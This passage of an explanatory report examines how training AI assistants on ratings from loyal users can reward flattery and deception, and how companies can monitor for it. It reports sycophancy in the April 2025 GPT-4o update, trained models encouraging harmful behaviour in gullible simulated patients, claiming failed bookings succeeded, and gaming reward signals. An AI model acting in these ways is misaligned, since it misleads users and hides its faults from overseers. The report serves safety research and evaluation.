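| 55% | 50% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 80% | 61% | 0.43 | 90% |
| 100% | 69% | 0.80 | 98% |

Loyal raters can make training less effective even when they are a minority. Without them, training almost eliminates invented sources. When they supply 30% of the comparisons, the assistant still invents a source 11% of the time.

Loyal users' influence on training depends on their share of the comparisons rather than their share of users. If 20% of users are loyal and each supplies five times as many comparisons as other users do, they provide 56% of all comparisons. If only 1% are loyal, each would have to supply about 120 times as many to reach the same share. Loyal users are therefore unlikely to supply most of the comparisons for a mass-market assistant, though they could for a companion app.

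The ranking rule gives some protection against a devoted minority because, as Halpern and colleagues note, it favors replies most people find acceptable over divisive ones. A reply that loyal users love and others hate may therefore lose to a bland one. The protection is limited because a comparison records only which reply a rater chose, not how strongly she objected to the other. In the example, A would win once loyal raters supplied about 72% of the comparisons, even if the other raters never chose it.

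A reward model's training data usually doesn't show that a close result comes from two groups who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) calls the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the ratings but the reward model never receives it. Real reward models may also score replies further apart than the formula implies. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that they scored replies about as far apart when raters disagreed as when raters agreed. Some developers make this worse by recording only the majority's choice, which turns a narrow win into a clear one.

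### Whether ordinary reward models favor flattery

Preference data doesn't always favor agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons and used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each reply agreed with them.

In Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, users preferred the more agreeable reply in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In Community Alignment, which collects comparisons from people in five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. Much of this preference for agreement appeared when the user was right, so it wasn't necessarily a preference for flattery.

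The two collections differed most on claims about moral or personal matters that the grader considered wrong. Raters in Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favored the less agreeable one. The collections also contain different conversations, so the difference may not be due entirely to the raters.

One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions. In Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher John Schulman suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia make a similar conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), on the grounds that a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer a reply that repeats it. None of them has tested the idea. If it is right,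 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are especially risky as training data, since they always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

Shapira and colleagues tested how existing reward models score replies to a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected him. For 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had a higher average score. When the researchers optimized for the reward model's score, by having a model write several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one, agreement with the wrong answer became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

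Sharma and colleagues used the same method, known as best-of-N, to test whether a reward model for helpful, honest and harmless replies would favor disempowering ones, as Claude users seemed to in their thumbs ratings. They had an AI model invent 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 that most easily drew out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged which were disempowering.

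Choosing the reply that the reward model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. The reward model evidently neither favored them, as users apparently did, nor penalized them. But the AI judge that classified the replies was noisy. It sometimes classified similar replies differently, or treated identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best". These errors could hide a real preference in the reward model for or against disempowering replies.

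### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave user feedback more influence in a short-lived GPT-4o update by adding a reward based on thumbs ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and trained it on more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Lambert thinks the thumbs reward was too easy to exploit, because training on several rewards tends to optimize the simplest one.

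OpenAI built many versions of the update and ran A/B tests of a handful on small groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the replies from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back daily when they had it.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly, and that the team created a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that some testers sensed a problem but that the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against good results everywhere else, and it decided to release the update.

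The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

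The episode shows that training can reward agreeable replies, but it doesn't show that loyalty was responsible. OpenAI hasn't said whether devoted users supplied more of the thumbs-ups. Training could have rewarded agreeable replies even if they didn't, because people also prefer flattery from assistants they have just met.

User reactions also helped expose the fault. The A/B tests averaged users' clicks, choices and visits, but users who complained described what was wrong. People who shared their conversations publicly could see that ChatGPT was praising everyone, which is hard to tell from one conversation.

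But the outcry didn't end the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored as the default for hundreds of millions of people. Users may react more strongly to a sudden change than to a fault they have grown used to.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in testing phase. Volunteers can describe problems that don't show up in averages, but the assistant's admirers may be overrepresented among them.

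### Experiments in training on user feedback

The 55% threshold applies only if loyal users and other people rate similar conversations. A reward model scores each reply in the context of the conversation. If loyal users' conversations look different, perhaps because they use a pet name for the assistant, nearly all the ratings for such conversations will come from loyal users. Training could then teach the assistant to misbehave with loyal users, however few they are, and behave well with everyone else.

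Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that this is possible with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users. In one setting, the assistant acted as a therapist. Some of its simulated patients approved when it encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

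Even when these patients made up only 2% of the total, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups. After this training, the assistant scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

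In another setting, the assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. Even users who were neither loyal nor gullible could reward this behavior, because they couldn't see that the tool had failed.

These experiments show what can happen when an assistant is trained on such ratings, but they don't measure how often real people give them. Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated patients to reward harmful encouragement, and they acknowledge that these ratings don't represent those of most users. Nobody has shown that people attached to an assistant would rate it the same way.

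In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote competing messages, the audience chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning messages. They told the models to stay truthful, but harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons between trained and untrained models.

For example, one model's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts also became more popular, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful. The researchers also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

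The closest test with real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. Users gave one to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

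| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The chatbot became more cheerful and started saying goodbye more often, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still talking. The reward model also penalized some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

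Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This fits the idea that user feedback can teach an assistant to create attachment, but Han and colleagues didn't measure attachment or whether attached users gave a larger share of the hearts. The extra goodbyes may even have reduced attachment by ending conversations that people wanted to continue.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured attachment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In randomized trials, they adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. People generally preferred the relationship-seeking versions. Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate setting, and people liked the strongest setting less.

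This suggests that the feedback loop has a limit, since users push back when an assistant becomes too intimate. But the limit does little to prevent attachment, because an assistant trained to maximize engagement would tend to end up near the moderate setting, where attachment was also highest.

### What developers do about it

**Other reward signals.** Developers usually combine user approval with other rewards, such as scores for accuracy or safety. These help only if they carry enough weight, as OpenAI discovered, and cover the relevant misbehavior. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. The chatbot would then earn no reward for needless goodbyes, but it could still earn one for a harmful reply that scored well for helpfulness.

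Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making the assistant more sycophantic. In the earlier example, a similar penalty for inventing a source would need to be 0.43 when loyal raters supplied 80% of the comparisons. The assistant would then invent a source just as often as it did before training. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect the fault, and an assistant could learn to agree in subtler ways that the detector misses.

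Companies can also ask people other than the user to rate replies. The assistant usually knows nothing about these raters, so it can't adapt to each one's weaknesses. But they may not know whether a message written for a user to send to a sister is fair to her, and if they can't see that a booking failed, they will be fooled as easily as the user.

Another option is to have an AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues found that this often helped, but in the booking experiment the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to discourage users from booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests.

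A company can write down how its assistant should behave and have an AI judge score replies against those rules, so that a user's affection for the assistant doesn't directly affect the score. However, having rules doesn't ensure that the assistant follows them. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April update.

Training without human ratings can also encourage flattery if the principles that guide it are badly chosen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions either emphasized or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, emphasizing these values made inappropriate agreement about three percentage points more common. The researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and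 reduced it in others. People still have to decide how a judge should weigh kindness against correction, and they may consult the same users whose ratings caused the problem.

**Delayed feedback.** After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues also recommend training on long-term outcomes. Waiting to collect feedback gives people time to discover that a source the assistant cited doesn't exist or to regret a message it wrote for them.

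Asking users for ratings later doesn't help if they never discover the harm. A user who still believes a flattering falsehood after a month will probably still be satisfied, and a loyal user may keep coming back even after she learns the truth. Return visits also favored the HH version, although they measured only whether people came back from day to day. A company could instead ask users what happened after they followed the advice, but it would hear only from those willing to answer.

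Delayed feedback is also harder to train on. Han and colleagues report that long-term signals such as retention are hard for reward models to predict. If a user leaves after hundreds of conversations, the company has to work out which replies drove her away before it can train the assistant to avoid them.

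## How can monitoring detect misbehavior that loyal users do not report?

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Loyal users supply 60% of an assistant's thumbs ratings when an update makes it start deceiving people. The share of thumbs-ups falls from 90% to 88% among loyal users and from 80% to 60% among everyone else. The average, in percent, changes like this:

$$\text{before: } 0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 80 = 86$$

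$$\text{after: } 0.6 \times 88 + 0.4 \times 60 = 76.8$$

These figures are for an assistant that deceives people in every conversation, and any company would notice a fall of 9.2 points. If the assistant deceives people in only 2% of conversations, the average falls by 2% of 9.2 points, or about 0.18 points, which is easy to mistake for chance.

The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of ratings, *n*, that the company needs from before the update and again from after it:

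$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of thumbs-ups before and after, and the terms in square brackets measure how much ratings vary by chance. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a test for changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With *p*₁ = 0.86 and *p*₂ = 0.85816, *n* is about 560,000. If users rate 0.6% of replies, as the Google developers did, the company needs more than 90 million replies in each period. It probably needs even more, because the formula treats ratings as independent, but one person's ratings tend to be alike.

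The company needs far fewer ratings if it knows where to look, as the same formula shows.

| Ratings compared | Thumbs-ups before and after | Ratings needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal users, all conversations | 90% and 89.96% | 8.8 million |
| Everyone, all conversations | 86% and 85.8% | 560,000 |
| Other users, all conversations | 80% and 79.6% | 160,000 |
| Everyone, affected conversations only | 86% and 76.8% | 280 |

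Collecting more ratings doesn't help detect misbehavior if the critics stop giving them. Suppose again that the assistant deceives people in every conversation, but all users except the loyal ones quit or stop rating it. The average rises from 86% to 88%, because people's changed opinions lower it by 9.2 points and the change in who is rating raises it by 11.2. If about 88% of the other users quit or stopped rating, the two effects would cancel out and the average would stay at 86%.

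### A rising average with a changing pool of raters

Claude's thumbs ratings show that a real average can be hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues sampled about 43,000 rated conversations from each month between October 2024 and October 2025, plus a few thousand from November. The share of thumbs-ups rose from 75.7% to 83.7% over the full year, despite a dip to 72.8% in December 2024. Meanwhile, their classifier flagged a growing share of conversations for moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, with the sharpest increase around June 2025.

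Users rated flagged conversations more favorably than others, but that can explain only a small part of the 8-point rise in approval. Flagged conversations stayed below 10% of the total. Even if their share had grown from zero to 10% and every one had earned a thumbs-up, approval would have risen by only about 2.4 points. Most of the increase must have come from better models or from changes in who gave feedback and which topics it covered.

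Software development, the largest topic, made up a shrinking share of rated conversations, while riskier topics such as mental health and relationships grew. But the flagged share also rose within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase.

More of the users also showed signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether existing users had become more willing to talk about their troubles or whether more vulnerable people had started giving feedback. The increase in flagged conversations roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it built up over several months, so the releases alone probably didn't cause it.

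Claude may well have been getting better for most people, as the approval figures suggested, but the average couldn't show whether a small group was being misled more often. A monthly sample of 43,000 can reliably detect only falls of about 0.7 points or more, nearly four times the fall in the example.

### Splitting the results and following people who leave

A first step is to report results for loyal users and other users separately, as Fox News did when it split MAGA Republicans from the rest. A company can tell from its records how long each person has used the assistant, but length of use is a poor substitute for attachment because it may only reflect habit. Measuring attachment requires a survey or a classifier like the one Sharma and colleagues used.

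The company should group users by how they felt before the update, so that fans who become disillusioned stay in the fan group. It should monitor both groups, because brand research suggests that attached users sometimes react more strongly than others to a serious failure. A sudden fall in their approval could therefore be the clearest warning available.

Splitting the results leaves fewer ratings in each group, and a company that tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even when nothing has changed. Splitting also doesn't reveal misbehavior that no group notices.

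The company can account for departures by continuing to count everyone who used the assistant before the update. In the example, suppose there were 100 raters and the 40 who weren't loyal have left. About 53 of the remaining 60 approve. Approval among the original 100 is then between about 53%, if none of the missing people approve, and about 93%, if all of them do. Montagnes, Peskowitz and McCrain used the same kind of bounds for voters who had stopped calling themselves Republicans.

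That range is too wide to be very useful, so the company would have to survey a random sample of the missing people, though the angriest may not respond. Some will have stopped rating the assistant but still use it, which the company can check in its logs. Others may have left over the price.

### Hiding the model's name

People who know which model they are using may rate its name as well as its replies. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) tested this with 162 people, who each worked on three tasks with a GPT or Claude model. A third saw the model's correct name, a third saw the name of a more capable model, and a third saw the name of a less capable one. The study concluded that people's evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. But it had only nine people for each combination of real model and displayed name, and the names changed people's expectations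 of the model, which are different from attachment to it.

Labels can also lower ratings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labeled as AI-written about 0.27 standard deviations less empathic and 0.28 less reliable than advice labeled as human, but just as easy to understand. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a similar experiment in which an AI wrote all the replies, and people still found those labeled as human more empathetic.

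The protest over GPT-4o prompted two blind comparisons with GPT-5. In one, Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human evaluations and training data, paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations. Participants wrote their own prompts, on subjects such as life advice and venting, and compared the two models' replies. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the other 9% were ties.

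If people had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in eight, so this isn't the clear preference for GPT-4o that Surge AI called it. Raters marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy in 9% of conversations, compared with 2% for GPT-5, but still liked it at least as much overall. Hiding the models' names can remove favoritism toward a brand, but it doesn't stop people from enjoying flattery.

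The other comparison was a public website by an anonymous developer, which VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* described about two weeks after GPT-5's release. Visitors chose between unlabeled replies and then learned which model they had favored. A slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but this is weak evidence because they had chosen both to take the test and to share the outcome.

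The developer had told both models to answer briefly and without formatting, because it was otherwise too easy to tell them apart. The instruction made the blind test less realistic, because it removed much of the expansive manner that GPT-4o's admirers liked.

GPT-4o did not win easily, though someone who had read only the protest posts might have expected it to. This doesn't show that the protesters imagined a difference, because neither comparison examined them separately. A better test would ask users attached to GPT-4o to compare the two models twice, once with the names showing and once with them hidden. The difference between their choices would show how much the name influenced them.

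Hiding model names is harder in a live product. After the protest, OpenAI said it would make clearer which model was answering, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user alleged that ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5 while still displaying GPT-4o's name. "I have the right to know who I'm talking to," the user wrote. Secret blind tests could lose such users' trust even if the replies are good, so a company would do better to recruit volunteers for blind tests.

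### Asking what happened

When a company asks a user how satisfied she is, she can weigh a lie against everything she likes about the assistant. That is harder to do when the company asks whether the assistant cited a source she couldn't find or claimed to have done something it hadn't.

Health researchers have already faced this problem with patient surveys, which at first mostly measured satisfaction. According to *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China*, it became clear from the 1990s that satisfaction scores were not very sensitive or useful for improving care. Surveys in developed countries then moved toward asking patients what had or hadn't happened to them.

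*The importance of combining open-ended and closed-ended questions* reports that hospital patients in a national survey in Israel tended to give high satisfaction scores even when they also wrote down a complaint. They did this much more often when the complaint was about doctors and nurses than about conditions in the hospital. The researchers suggest that patients were reluctant to give medical staff a low score. Some of the complaints may have been too minor to matter, though patients had taken the trouble to write them down. A user attached to an AI companion that has comforted her might be similarly reluctant to give it a low score.

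Specific questions don't remove all the bias. *ASK ME!* asked patients about their experiences with safety in outpatient care, and most of the answers were still positive. Good care may be one reason, but the paper also mentions loyalty and gratitude. It recommends comparing scores with one another to find weak spots, and paying less attention to how high they are.

An AI company has one advantage over a hospital, because it may have a record of the conversation. It can check whether a source the assistant cited existed, so it doesn't have to rely on the answer of a user who wants to show support for the assistant. In *Investigating the meaning of 'good' or 'very good' patient evaluations of care*, Burt, Newbould and colleagues (2017) filmed 50 patients seeing their family doctors, had them fill in a questionnaire straight afterwards, and later interviewed them while playing back the recording.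 AI companies could similarly go through a highly rated conversation with a volunteer who had rated it and ask what she had thought of each reply.

None of this works for events that users never noticed.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

Sometimes the company can wait to ask for feedback until the user has seen the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of this with 200 human participants in a simulated online shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on a chatbot to learn which products met it. Half used a model trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. An AI model playing the customer provided the training feedback.

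Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and could return it. Afterward, everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Model's training | First rating | Second rating | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback with simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

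The two models' first ratings were almost the same, with the worse model slightly ahead, so a company that collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better model. The second ratings differed by more than a full point. For the model trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings had no significant correlation with how well the purchase had served the buyer.

These participants had no history with the chatbot, and the researchers told them whether they had bought the right thing. A loyal user might blame the shop instead of the chatbot, and many real users never learn how a decision turned out. Still, a second question takes little effort to ask, and it should work well for advice whose results people will see within weeks.

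### Hearing from people who never used the assistant

People who are discussed in a conversation but aren't part of it can't rate the assistant's response, even when it judges them unfairly. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the conversations they flagged were about somebody other than the user. When an assistant risked giving users false beliefs about the world, the most common subject was another person's thoughts or feelings. Users who left moral judgments to the assistant most often asked it to judge somebody in their lives. The assistant called partners "narcissistic" or "toxic" after hearing only the user's side of the story.

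A company could accept reports from anyone, without requiring an account. This would suit cases like the Grok scandal, where people could see the sexualized images and knew Grok had made them. It would miss most private harm, because a person who receives a cruel message rarely knows that an AI wrote it. The company would also struggle to check a report without finding the conversation it came from, and an organized campaign could flood it with complaints. The number of reports is therefore a bad measure of how common a harm is, but a single well-documented report can reveal a kind of harm the company hadn't thought to look for.

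### Having an AI read the conversations

An AI classifier can search for misbehavior even if no one complains. In the opening example, it could find the affected conversations, and 280 ratings of those could be as informative as 560,000 ratings of all conversations. The company would also need ratings of similar conversations in which nothing went wrong, so that it could compare the two fairly.

Rare harms are difficult to count with a classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of severe cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If severe cases make up 0.076% of conversations, as severe reality distortion did on Claude, only about 6% of the flagged conversations are real cases. People would have to check a sample by hand. The number of flagged conversations could still show a trend if the classifier's error rates stay the same when a new model changes its style.

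Classifiers also make mistakes. The one that Sharma and colleagues built to find users who treated Claude as a master also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". And transcripts don't record what users do after they close the window. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, but they consider these figures a lower bound.

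Like loyal users, a classifier can be biased by an assistant's name. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged 30 short blog posts that the three models had written. The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the post. Claude picked its own posts as the best 60% of the time when they were labeled correctly, but only 18% of the time when they were labeled as Gemini's. The effect was large, although 30 posts is a small sample.

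Labels can bias AI judges even when they don't name a famous brand. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and then to score the selections on a seven-point scale. All ten scored a selection labeled "your own" higher than one labeled as another model's, by about 0.4 points on average. It made no difference which model had actually chosen it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that even irrelevant labels changed the verdicts of most of the AI judges it tested, although one way of prompting them almost eliminated the effect.

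Removing the labels may not be enough to stop models from favoring their own work. When Chae and colleagues hid the labels, they found that models no longer favored their own selections, after adjusting for quality and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But those selections contained no writing by the models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank all eight models' written answers to 620 real questions from doctors, without showing who wrote each answer. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. Revealing the names slightly reduced this bias. The models may have been responding to a familiar style, or to answers that fit their own idea of a good one.

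This matters for monitoring because companies often use their own models as judges. A version of Claude graded the Claude conversations. If it shares the assistant's blind spots, it could overlook replies that the assistant should not have written. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different developers, and a company should also compare the panel's verdicts with those of people who know the subject.

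### Bringing in outsiders

Unlike an independent auditor, a company has a release date to meet, which gives it a reason to play down problems it finds before a launch. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception before the April 2025 update, but said it had used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch. It then gave good A/B results more weight than its own testers' unease.

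Outsiders can put the same scripted conversations to every version of a model. Keeman and Keeman did this with GPT-4o and two newer models, and found that the models differed in how well they recognized a crisis. They describe the trade-off between the models as invisible to users, since nobody can see it by talking to one model about one problem. Outsiders can also use scripts to compare a new version with one from two years ago, which would reveal a slow decline.

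But a script covers only what its author thought of. It won't reproduce a relationship built up over hundreds of conversations, and the version of the assistant that developers can test may differ from the one in the app. Auditors can do more if the company lets them see its records, including how many people left and how it chose whom to survey. Auditors may also have interests of their own. Surge AI paid for its own comparison, but it sells the kind of human evaluation that the comparison advertised.

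### How to read a flat line

A fall in approval is worth investigating, but steady approval is weak evidence that the assistant is behaving well. The opening example shows why. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that an update has made the assistant deceive users in 2% of conversations, and a 50% chance that it has changed nothing. The company compares 43,000 ratings from before the update with 43,000 from after.

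The ratings have only a 12% chance of showing a statistically significant fall if the assistant is deceiving people, and a 2.5% chance if nothing has changed. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the assistant is deceiving people.

| Ratings in each period | If approval falls significantly | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 43,000 | 83% | 47% |
| 560,000 | 97% | 17% |

With 43,000 ratings, a fall in approval should worry the company a good deal, but flat approval barely changes the odds that the assistant is deceiving people. Flat approval across 560,000 ratings is reassuring, as long as the same kinds of people are still rating the assistant and some of them would notice deception. If nobody would notice, approval is equally likely to fall whether or not the assistant is deceiving people, so more ratings won't help.

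The figures for a fall in approval are too high for real life because the example leaves out other possible causes, such as a price rise or a political boycott like the one that followed OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. Improving the model could also lower approval, since users may dislike a model that has stopped flattering them. The company has to find out what people object to before deciding what to change.

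A company can also test in advance whether its approval ratings would respond to a particular fault by collecting ratings for a version known to have it. OpenAI in effect did this for sycophancy when it A/B tested its sycophantic April 2025 update, which users liked. For more harmful faults, a company would need volunteers who know that some replies are deliberately bad. They will be more suspicious than ordinary users, so if even they don't lower their ratings, ordinary users probably won't either.
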